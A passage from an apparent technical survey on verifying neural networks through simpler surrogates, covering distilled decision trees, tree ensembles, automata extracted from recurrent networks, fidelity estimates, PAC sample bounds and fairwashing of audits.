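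They therefore switched to a different teacher, an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), which is a classical control method that uses a model of the system to plan actions and has stability guarantees near the target. They distilled it into a new tree with one question and two leaves, each holding a linear formula for the force to apply.

To prove stability, they looked for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists, the state has to approach the target. A solver found one in 3.9 seconds. The region proved stable includes every state in which all the measurements are within 0.03 of the target. The proof again approximates the motion, this time with a polynomial of degree five.

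This proof shows that a tree distilled from a classical controller is stable near the target, in an approximate model. That could be useful to someone who plans to run the tree. The new tree was not derived from the original network, which is known to be unstable, so the proof is not evidence in that network's favour.

The Lyapunov function covers only the linear formula in the leaf that contains the target, so Bastani and colleagues keep only the part of the region inside that leaf's box. That leaves another technical gap, because a state can exit the box while its energy is falling, and the other formula then applies. A strict proof would use an energy level low enough that the whole region below it fits inside the box.

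### Many trees voting together

A single small tree often can't match a network, so people combine many trees into an ensemble. Each tree scores every possible answer, and the ensemble adds up the scores. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees both work this way.

Verification becomes hard again when the surrogate is an ensemble that adds the scores of several trees. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so the verifier has to consider combinations of leaves. With 20 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32²⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Checking robustness is NP-complete for ensembles, as it is for ReLU networks.

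Most combinations are impossible, however, because the boxes don't overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common point. Chen and colleagues use this fact by drawing a graph with a dot for every leaf and a line between any two leaves whose boxes overlap. A possible combination is then a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all joined to each other. The verifier looks for such a set whose total score changes the answer.

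With K trees, at most n leaves per tree and d measurements, the exact method takes time on the order of

n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller.

The 20 trees above require about 1.6 million steps with two measurements, which is easy, but about 10²² with seven, which is infeasible in the worst case. For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower limit on the distance instead of the exact distance. On an ensemble of 200 trees that classifies handwritten digits, this took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around ten minutes for an earlier exact method.

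Other tools have the same limits. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, found their verifier practical for up to 25 trees when the inputs had few dimensions. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced Veritas, which searches the most promising combinations first and keeps upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's output that are valid even if a user stops it early. In the experiments in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

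### A single tree in a control loop

Even a single tree becomes hard to verify when it controls a system over time. Schilling and colleagues studied whether a tree-controlled system always reaches a goal without entering a forbidden region. They proved that no algorithm can answer this in every case if the time is unlimited, even when each step only adds the chosen action to the current state.

The proof turns a simple kind of computer into a decision tree. The computer has two counters and a numbered list of instructions, each of which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. Computers of this kind can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every such computer whether it will stop. The system's state holds the two counters and the current instruction number. The tree's branches test the instruction number and whether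 the counter is zero, and the leaf outputs the changes to make to the state. The system reaches its goal exactly when the computer stops.

With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. This class includes every problem in NP and, most researchers believe, harder ones. The proof relies on extremely long horizons, so checking a small tree over 200 steps isn't necessarily difficult. Verification is also undecidable for systems controlled by a neural network, so trees have no theoretical advantage in this setting.

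### Following a set of states

Schilling and colleagues' practical method follows whole sets of states through time. In each round, it does the following:

1. Send the current set of states down the tree. If all of its states give the same answer to a question, the set follows that branch. Otherwise, cut the set in two.
2. When each piece has reached a leaf, compute a region that contains every state the system could pass through until the next decision, given that leaf's action.
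3. Check whether any of these regions touches the forbidden area.
4. Start again from the states that are possible at the end of the period.

Suppose the three-leaf tree controls a system whose θ and ω both start between −0.05 and 0.05. The tree's first test splits this set of states at θ = −0.014. The left part goes to leaf A and the right part to leaf C. Nothing reaches leaf B, because ω is never as low as −0.201. The method then computes where each part moves over the next 0.02 seconds, with a push to the left for one and a push to the right for the other.

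Step 2 covers the time between decisions as well as the moments of decision. A drone could leave its safety corridor and return before the next decision, and a method that checks only those moments would miss this.

The method is sound, but the computed regions are larger than the true ones, so an overlap with the forbidden area may be a false alarm. Most of the excess comes from step 1, where the method puts a box around a curved set before cutting it. The pieces can also multiply, and three leaves and 25 decisions could produce 3²⁵ of them, or about 850 billion. In practice, most sets fall entirely on one side of a question, so they don't need to be cut. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of cuts affects the difficulty more than the tree's size does.

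| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | It stays in its corridor and reaches the end |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright |
| Acrobot, a two-part swinging arm | 7 and 9 (two trees) | The free end reaches the target height |
| Mountain car | 9 | It reaches the top within 132 steps |

The cart-pole proof holds for unlimited time because the method eventually found no new combinations of angle and angular velocity, so none could appear later. The undecidability result doesn't prevent this, since it rules out only a method that always succeeds. The proof covers the pole but not the cart, which might still roll off the end of its track. König and colleagues tested a property that included the cart's position, which is one reason their result looks so much worse.

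An earlier team had verified the quadrotor's original network by dividing the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree without dividing the states. They report the time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another, both much shorter than the network took. But they trained the tree on only 500 of the network's decisions, so without the earlier team's direct proof, the tree's proof would be weak evidence about the network.

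Their method failed on a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts by hanging down.

König and colleagues use a similar method for systems that move in discrete steps, and they compare two ways of representing the sets. Boxes fit the tree's splits exactly but don't capture how measurements such as position and speed vary together. Zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with slanted sides, preserve those relationships under linear motion but don't fit the splits. Zonotopes worked better for a mountain car. In that test, 98.6% of the starting regions the method couldn't verify contained a real failure, so false alarms were rare.

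For cart-pole, the researchers used boxes, and memory was the main obstacle. Proofs for a group of directly trained trees reached 64 steps on average, and at least 93 after retraining on the trees' failures. By then, most runs had exhausted the memory of a large graphics processor.

### Tree ensembles against their neural teachers

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of trees with the networks they came from, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to imitate network policies, then verified the ensembles and the networks with the same overall method. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, storing aircraft parts for a factory and steering a small robot called Turtlebot.

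The method groups states according to a list of yes/no statements, such as "the truck is empty". For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy could move the system from one to the other. If no chain of moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If there is a chain, the method checks whether a real run could follow it. If no real run can, the method adds statements to make the groups finer and tries again. The solver is Veritas for tree ensembles and a specialised solver for neural networks.

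In almost all cases, fidelity was close to 1.00 and the ensemble reached the goal as often as its teacher network. The exception was the aircraft-parts task, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to train. Verifying the ensemble was faster than verifying the network in all but one case, often by several orders of magnitude. For some tasks, verification took seconds for the ensemble but had not finished after 12 hours for the network.

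The choice of solver accounts for much of this. When Jain and colleagues replaced Veritas with general-purpose solvers, verification was at least ten times slower on everything except the smallest block-stacking tasks. They also discarded any policy that behaved unsafely in test runs, so the results cover a favourable selection of both ensembles and networks.

*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) represents large sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes/no questions that share their repeated parts. The method starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds every state the policy can reach in one more step, until it finds an unsafe state or there are no new states to add. On the standard benchmarks, it verified more policies than the 2024 method and took less time. It requires every measurement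 to be a whole number within fixed limits, so it doesn't apply to Turtlebot or cart-pole.

Verifiers still cannot handle larger problems. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to verify tree ensembles in 13 domains after repairing the ensembles' known faults, but the verifiers often ran out of time.

The 2024 Turtlebot results bear most directly on whether a proof about a surrogate applies to the original network. One of the two networks would drive the robot into a wall. Jain and colleagues distilled it into tree ensembles, choosing those that agreed with it most often on 10,000 sampled states, and proved that the ensembles never drive the robot into the wall. At the last step before the collision, the ensembles turn the robot instead of driving it forward as the network does. The researchers had done nothing to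 encourage this difference, and describe it as a coincidence of training.

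## What to do when the surrogate fails its check

A failed check is easier to interpret than a passed one. The tree ensembles for Turtlebot passed their check, yet the network they came from drives the robot into a wall. A failed check usually produces a counterexample, which anyone can run on the original network. If the network also violates the property on that input, it is unsafe, however poorly the surrogate imitates it. A surrogate that is too inaccurate to support a proof can therefore still be good at finding faults.

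### Replaying a counterexample

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the surrogate on the counterexample. If it behaves safely, the fault lies in the verifier or in its model of the environment, such as a linear approximation of how a pole moves.
2. Run the original network on the same input. If the property covers many decisions, start the network in the same state and let it choose its own actions, because what matters is whether its own run goes wrong.
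3. If the network violates the property, stop. The counterexample refutes the network.
4. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious: it reveals a difference between the two models but no fault in the network. Add the input and the network's answer to the surrogate's training data, extract a new surrogate, and check again.

Step 4 assumes that the surrogate serves as evidence about the network. If the surrogate will replace the network, the counterexample is a real fault whatever the network does, and the surrogate needs repair.

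Replaying a counterexample on the original network requires an input that both models can take. For Atari Pong, somebody would first have to turn the tree's counterexample into a screen image.

A spurious counterexample establishes only that the network satisfies the property on that one input. Even after many rounds, a surrogate that passes its check does not prove that the network satisfies the property everywhere, unless the surrogate's construction guarantees that it covers everything the network can do.

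### A missed ball in toy Pong

In toy Pong, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with walls at the top and sides and a paddle at the bottom. The paddle extends L = 4 units to each side of its centre. With the ball at (x, y) and the paddle's centre at p, the player loses when

y = 0 and (x ≤ p − L or x ≥ p + L).

Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that this never happens if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed between 1 and 2 units per step. A solver can't follow an endless game step by step, so they proved a statement about a single bounce: a ball falling from the upper half will be moving upwards at some point within the next 40 steps. Only the paddle can turn a falling ball around. The ball loses no energy, so it then climbs to the top, bounces, and falls from the upper half again, and the same statement applies. The limit is 40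 steps because the slowest ball, moving 1 unit per step, needs that long to travel down the 20-unit screen and back.

As in the cart-pole proof, each step t has its own copy s_t of the state variables. The tree's boxes and the game's bounces together divide the possible states into regions S₁ to S_k, and within each region a single linear formula β_i gives the next state. The constraints for step t are

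if s_(t−1) is in S_i, then s_t = β_i · s_(t−1), for every i from 1 to k.

(The paper joins these statements with "or", but they must all hold together. A state outside S_i satisfies the i-th statement automatically, so "or" would allow any move at all.)

The remaining constraints describe a failure in which the ball starts in the upper half, is falling, and does not move upwards at any of the 40 steps. Any solution that Z3 finds describes a failing game move by move. If no solution exists, the tree never loses.

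The 31-node tree and the network had both played perfectly in tests, with the network lasting the maximum 250 steps in all 50 of its games. Z3 still found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. The first adds a question at the top of the tree that detects the troublesome states and chooses a safer action there. The second lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9 and leaves the tree unchanged. When they reran the check after each repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Every check took just under five seconds.

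Because the longer paddle changes the game, a proof that relies on it is useful only to someone who can make the same change to the real system. Adding the extra question instead changes the tree, and the proof then covers the repaired tree in the original game.

Neither proof covers the network. Bastani and colleagues report that the network didn't have this counterexample, but that they couldn't tell whether it had others. They also don't say whether the network takes the safer action, so the repair may not have made the tree a better imitation of the network. They left automatic repair to future work.

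### Counterexamples from a crude approximation

Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) tried a much cruder surrogate in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*. Their original networks predict how a substance drifts, spreads and decays along a line, a process described by a partial differential equation (PDE). The title calls these networks themselves surrogates because they stand in for slow simulations.

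Each layer adds the results of two calculations. One treats every point on the line separately. The other, the spectral path, mixes information from all the points, which gives the solver a very large number of terms. The "frozen" model replaces the spectral path with a constant, its output for one reference input. With 64 points, this cuts the number of terms by a factor of roughly 64.

They froze eight networks with between 117 and 3,249 parameters and checked two properties with Z3.

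| Property | Result for the frozen models | Result for the original networks |
|---|---|---|
| The average concentration rises by no more than 0.05 | Counterexamples for 4 of 8, no answer in time for the other 4 | 3 of the 4 counterexamples confirmed |
| No concentration becomes negative | Proved for all 8 | Nothing proved |

The three confirmed counterexamples raised the average by 0.25 to 0.63 on the original networks. The fourth raised it by only 0.02, which the property allows. Three networks therefore violate the property, and a model that ignores half of each layer's response to the input was enough to find the violations.

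The eight proofs are much weaker evidence. The original networks produced no negative concentrations in tests, which is mildly reassuring. But Baheri and Laguna Peralta also encoded ten smaller networks exactly, without freezing anything, and eight of them failed the same property. Z3 found violations in five, proved two safe and ran out of time on three. A direct search then found violations in those three.

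The direct search adjusts an input step by step to make the network's output worse, and it needs no surrogate. It is also worth trying for anyone who only wants counterexamples.

### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of internal numbers after each one. In the work below, it accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The natural surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each symbol. Standard algorithms can determine whether an automaton accepts any sequence that a property forbids, even though there are infinitely many sequences.

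In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extract the automaton with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which can be answered by running the network once. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence and, if not, where they differ.

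Nobody can answer the second kind of query exactly, so Weiss and colleagues build another rough model by grouping the network's internal states. They compare it with the automaton, and when the two disagree on an input sequence, they run the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L\* uses the sequence to improve it. If the rough model is wrong, they split one of its groups. Extraction stops when the two models agree, but both may still differ from the network. In one experiment, extraction stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

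Extraction is very good at finding a network's mistakes. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, extraction showed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The last automaton extracted from this network had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples, so a proof about it would have been worthless, but the mistakes it helped to find were real.

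Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), check the property during extraction instead of waiting for a finished automaton:

1. L\* runs the network on sequences of its choice and proposes an automaton.
2. A standard algorithm looks for a forbidden sequence that the automaton accepts.
3. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, report a counterexample and stop. Otherwise, give the sequence to L\* and return to step 1.
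4. If there is none, draw random sequences and look for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If one turns up, give it to L\* and return to step 1. If none does, report "property satisfied".

Early automata are small and inaccurate, but checking them is quick and often reveals a real mistake. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), an extended version of the paper, compares this loop with two simpler methods on 30 networks and 138 properties.

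| Method | Properties found violated | Average time | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing of the network | 122 | 92 seconds | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 seconds | 3,701,916 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 seconds | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but its counterexamples averaged 111 symbols, compared with 11 for the loop. Short counterexamples are easier to understand, and the automaton can also show how to extend them. In one counterexample, "abcee", the prefix "abce" formed a cycle in the automaton. The researchers repeated "abce" between 1 and 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted all 100 sequences. An automated version of this test found a similar family of mistakes for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

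### What a "property satisfied" verdict is worth

A counterexample from the loop is certain, because the network itself has accepted a forbidden sequence. "Property satisfied" is a statistical verdict. By step 4, the algorithm has proved that the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence. Any forbidden sequence that the network accepts must therefore be one that the automaton rejects, so for a random sequence,

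P(forbidden, but the network accepts it) ≤ P(the automaton rejects it, but the network accepts it).

Sampling limits the right-hand side. If no disagreement of this kind turns up in enough samples, then with confidence 1 − γ its probability is below ε. After n earlier rounds of sampling, the required number of samples is

(1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) · ln 2).

In the comparison, ε and γ were both 0.0005, so the check required about 16,600 samples in the first round and 29,100 in the tenth. The number rises because each round gives a bad automaton another chance to pass by luck.

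A network that wrongly accepts one random sequence in 10,000 can satisfy this guarantee. The guarantee also covers only sequences drawn the same way as the samples, and real inputs may look quite different. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried three ways of drawing sequences, and the loop found violations of 94, 109 and 30 properties. Even the best of the three missed at least 13 violated properties, since random testing found 122.

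*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* takes a related approach and learns an automaton for the violations, which are the sequences that the network accepts but the property forbids. Here too, any sequence the method returns is certain to be a violation, but an empty result only limits the probability of violations.

### Shortcuts in network-security models

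A person can also do the check by reading the surrogate and looking for rules that make no sense. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for this called TRUSTEE. It extracts several decision trees from a model, prunes each to the branches that handle the most inputs, and keeps the tree that agrees best with the others. An expert then studies the tree for signs that the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that works on the training data but has little to do with the task.

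One published network distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic with near-perfect accuracy. The tree extracted from it had only three splits, each on one of the 784 bytes in a sample, and matched the network on every test case. The bytes had no real connection to VPN use. The two kinds of traffic had been recorded in different formats, so byte 49 usually held a protocol number in VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the others.

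Jacobs and colleagues then tested this explanation on the network. They changed the three bytes in the VPN samples so that the tree would misclassify every one of those samples. The network's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, stayed at 0.955. When they scrambled the first 128 bytes, it fell to 0.398, which they compare to flipping a coin.

The tree was therefore wrong about which bytes the network needed, even though its measured fidelity was perfect. It still led the researchers to a real fault in the network, which relied on recording artefacts near the start of each sample and could switch from one to another. Only the experiments on the network could show which part of the explanation was true, and the same holds for explanations of circuits inside language models.

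In another case, the tree suggested that an intrusion detector recognised port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, by the absence of a second packet. On a university network, most port scans did include a second packet, and the detector caught only 14% of the scans. It also missed all 1,344 attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but a model may still be untrustworthy if none is found. In a follow-up, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report on nine models from eight published papers, all with F1 scores close to 1. They judged none of them credible and traced every problem to the training data. They chose the papers through an informal survey, so the result doesn't show how common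 such faults are across the field.

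## Measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the network

The tree that Jacobs and colleagues extracted from the VPN detector matched the network on every test case, but the two models disagreed once the researchers changed three bytes in the inputs. The tree's perfect score applied only to the original test inputs.

Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution D, on which the surrogate g and the original network f give the same answer:

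fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from D.

The disagreement rate is 1 minus the fidelity. People estimate both by running the two models on the same sample of inputs and counting how often their outputs match.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Suppose a network misreads 5% of stop signs and its surrogate reads them all correctly. The surrogate is more accurate than the network, but a proof that the surrogate always recognises stop signs would not reveal the network's errors. A surrogate used as evidence about a network must also reproduce the network's mistakes.

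High accuracy can also make fidelity look better than it is. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) give the example of three unrelated models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second agrees with the third more often because it is more accurate, not because it is a better copy.

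Their remedy is a control in which they distil a second student (the simpler or newly trained model) from a different teacher (the model it imitates) and measure how often this student agrees with the first teacher. In their experiments, its agreement rate was often close to that of the first teacher's own student.

### Choices that change the number

The first choice is whether to test on new inputs, since only the agreement rate on those estimates the surrogate's fidelity in use. In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, a student agreed with its teacher on 95% of the images used for distillation but on fewer than 80% of new ones.

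For a policy, the evaluator also has to choose whether to sample states from the network's runs or the surrogate's. Suppose a network drives a car for 1,000 steps, and the surrogate would choose a different action in only one of the states the network visits. Fidelity is then 99.9% on the network's states. If the surrogate drives instead, it takes that different action at step 100, leaves the usual route, and disagrees with the network in half of the remaining 900 states, so fidelity on the surrogate's states is about 55%.

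If the network will control the car, the right states to sample are the ones the network reaches while driving, because its decisions have consequences there. Fidelity matters much less if the surrogate will control the car, because the proof already covers the model that runs. VIPER's training pool mixes states reached by the network with states reached by the surrogate, so an agreement rate measured on that pool doesn't fit either case.

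Class imbalance can distort fidelity even more. If a network brakes in 1% of states, a surrogate that never brakes has a fidelity of 99%. Reporting fidelity separately for each of the network's actions would show 100% for the states where the network doesn't brake and 0% for the states where it does.

Fidelity can also differ between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 13.5% between groups for surrogates that imitate a whole model. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures both the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average, and the mean difference in fidelity between groups.

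### No disagreements in 20,000 samples

If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996), rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) describes it as an approximation to the exact Clopper–Pearson limit.

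If the surrogate and the network never disagree in 20,000 samples, the disagreement rate is at most 3/20,000, or 0.015%, with 95% confidence. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so this limit still allows about five disagreements an hour. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million samples without a disagreement. A single disagreement in n samples raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

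The rule requires independent samples, and consecutive states of one run are not independent. If the 20,000 states come from 100 runs of 200 steps, it is safer to count runs. If none of the 100 runs contains a disagreement, the rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of runs that contain one. The calculation also requires new samples that were not used to train the surrogate or to choose it from several candidates.

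As in the example with a million inputs, the 0.015% limit on disagreements also limits how often the network can violate a property proved for the surrogate. But if the property concerns one decision at a time, it is simpler to check the network's own answers on the same 20,000 inputs. If none violates the property, the 3/n rule gives the same 0.015% limit without a surrogate or a proof. The advantage of using a surrogate is that one sample of agreements covers every property anyone proves about it, including properties they think of later.

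### PAC guarantees for extracted trees

Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the disagreement rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The 3/n rule is a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05 and ε = 3/n. PAC theory can also provide a guarantee from the training sample, without a fresh test.

Suppose an algorithm picks a tree from a finite collection H, and the tree matches the network on all m training inputs. A tree with a disagreement rate above ε has at most a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of doing so, which is below e^(−εm). But the algorithm could have picked any tree in H, so the chance that some bad tree passes by luck can be as high as |H| · e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of trees. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

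m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

Extracted trees rarely match a network perfectly even on the training sample. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2025), therefore allow up to k mismatches, and their formula is

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln( |H| · (k + 1) / (δ · εᵏ) ) + k.

Ozaki and colleagues' algorithm, TREPAC, runs the network on m inputs and grows a tree until it has at most k mismatches or reaches a size limit. If it stops with more than k mismatches, this formula gives no guarantee. Ozaki and colleagues assume that some tree in H matches the network exactly. This ensures that a good tree exists, but the counting argument above doesn't need it.

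The tests of TREPAC used four language models, two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word. Each sentence had a blank followed by a birth period, a place and an occupation, as in "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the model filled the blank with "he" or "she". With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gave sample sizes from 132 inputs (for trees with 3 questions and no mismatches) to 479 (for trees with 18 questions and up to 15 mismatches). The average share of mismatches on the training sample stayed below 0.2 in every setting. Half of the extracted trees contained the rule "nurse → female", which fits earlier evidence of gender bias in these models.

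Some of those sample sizes are a little too small. The published proof omits a factor for the number of ways to choose which samples are mismatches, and restoring it raises the largest sample from 479 to about 494. The sizes also assume that there are n²² different trees with n questions about 22 features. For 18 questions there are more, because there are 22¹⁸ ways to assign the features for each of about 480 million tree shapes. Using this larger count raises the sample for no mismatches from 329 to about 390.

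A bigger limitation is that the template produces only 360 sentences, and five of the sixteen sample sizes are larger than that. The experiment demonstrates the method on a problem that didn't need it, because running each language model on all 360 sentences would have given the exact fidelity of every tree.

A fresh test also needs far fewer inputs. With the same ε and δ, 11 new inputs without a disagreement are enough, because we only have to rule out one tree instead of billions. The larger training sample makes sense when fresh inputs are scarce, but people who can run the network usually have as many as they want.

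### When a network can be distilled efficiently

These formulas give the number of samples needed but don't show how to find a good tree, or whether one exists. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, treats this as a separate problem called PAC-distillation. The algorithm receives the network, including its weights, and random inputs from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a model from a chosen simpler class that disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Ordinary PAC learning is harder because the learner sees only the network's answers on the sampled inputs.

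If the simpler class can match every network in question as closely as desired, the number of samples needed is proportional to (1/ε) · ln(1/δ), however many models the class contains. The obstacle is computing time, because finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, even for an algorithm that can run the network on any input but can't look inside it.

Boix-Adserà avoids this problem by looking inside the network. The method assumes that the network already computes a small decision tree, even though nobody has written that tree down. It also assumes a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that weighted sums of a network's internal activations express the important features of its input. Here the features are the tree's partial paths. If one path begins "x₃ is true, x₇ is false", some weighted sum of the activations, with weights that are not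 too large, must equal 1 for every input that passes both tests and 0 for every other input.

The algorithm has two phases:

1. Start with the empty path and extend it by every possible test. For each extended path, train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to recognise the inputs that follow it. Keep the paths for which the probe succeeds, extend those, and repeat.
2. Find the tree that best matches the network among all trees built from the remaining paths.

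The first phase stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of paths with small weights. For inputs spread uniformly over all combinations of true and false, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree and the other quantities involved. For other distributions it can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

Boix-Adserà trained networks on 20 random trees, two to five questions deep, with 100 true/false inputs. At the widest search settings, the algorithm recovered 19 of the trees with no measurable error and the remaining tree with 97% agreement. For the deepest trees, it needed about 540,000 probes, or 0.02% of all possible probes.

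This is encouraging evidence for the hypothesis, but the setting was favorable because every network had learned a small tree by design. A network trained on photographs or driving data may not compute anything close to a small tree, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The theory also covers finding the best available imitation of such a network, but that can take many more samples, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

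### Where the violations can hide

None of these guarantees covers every input. Suppose a surrogate and a network disagree on one input in 100,000, and the network violates the property on every one of those inputs. A test with 20,000 random samples has an 82% chance of finding no disagreement. In that case, the tester correctly reports a disagreement rate below 0.015% even though the network is unsafe.

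When ε is large, a surrogate can disagree with the network on an entire category of inputs and still meet the guarantee. In Ozaki and colleagues' experiment, 45 of the 360 sentences concern nurses. If all sentences are equally likely, a tree that disagreed with the network on all 45 and no others would have a disagreement rate of 12.5%, which is within the 20% that the guarantee allows.

Testing more samples shrinks the region where the surrogate and the network could disagree undetected, but, as with the extracted automata, this holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples.

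### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues found that on easy problems, enough training can remove nearly all disagreement between a teacher and a student of the same size. They distilled a small network for handwritten digits into another with the same architecture, using plenty of examples, and the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

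The student disagrees with its teacher because training doesn't find the weights that would make them match. The student's size can't be the cause, since a student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights. In a simplified experiment, a student that trained for 5,000 passes through the data, at least ten times the usual number, still agreed with its teacher on only 83.3% of the training images. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the researchers started the student's weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's, but not when they started them 25% of the way.

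Better fidelity doesn't always mean better accuracy. Some students with the same architecture as their teachers were more accurate than those teachers, so they must have disagreed with them on some inputs.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data and found that students gained more accuracy from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers, though this agreement, or fidelity, never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation brings a student's reasoning closer to its teacher's, but that this closeness correlates only weakly with the student's performance. A surrogate's good performance is therefore poor evidence of its fidelity, and the two need to be measured separately.

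These tasks are hard and have many possible answers. Policies that choose among a few actions are often easier to copy, as Jain and colleagues found with most of their tree ensembles. But even a close copy can differ from the original in cases that matter, as the Turtlebot ensembles did.

### Choosing a surrogate that looks fair

The Turtlebot difference was accidental, but somebody who wants a surrogate to look better than the network can create such a difference on purpose. Research on fairness shows how easy this is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company with an unfair model shows an auditor a simple, fairer surrogate as the explanation of its decisions.

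They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for short rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · length,

where β and λ set the importance of fairness and brevity. It produces up to 50 candidates per run, and the company can pick whichever it likes.

One original model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen surrogate had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. Another original model predicted whether offenders would reoffend, with a gap of 0.17 between racial groups. Its surrogate had a gap of 0.080 and a fidelity of 74.8%.

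The arithmetic of the income example makes this less surprising. To cut the gap by 0.072, a surrogate has to change the answer for 7.2% of one group. If the groups are equal in size, that is 3.6% of everyone, which is less than the 9.2% on which a surrogate with 90.8% fidelity disagrees with the network.

The originals in those two examples were random forests. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the test to neural networks and other models on four datasets. They found surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the original, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%, respectively. The surrogates did about as well on people whose data was not used to build them, so a fresh test sample would not have exposed most of them.

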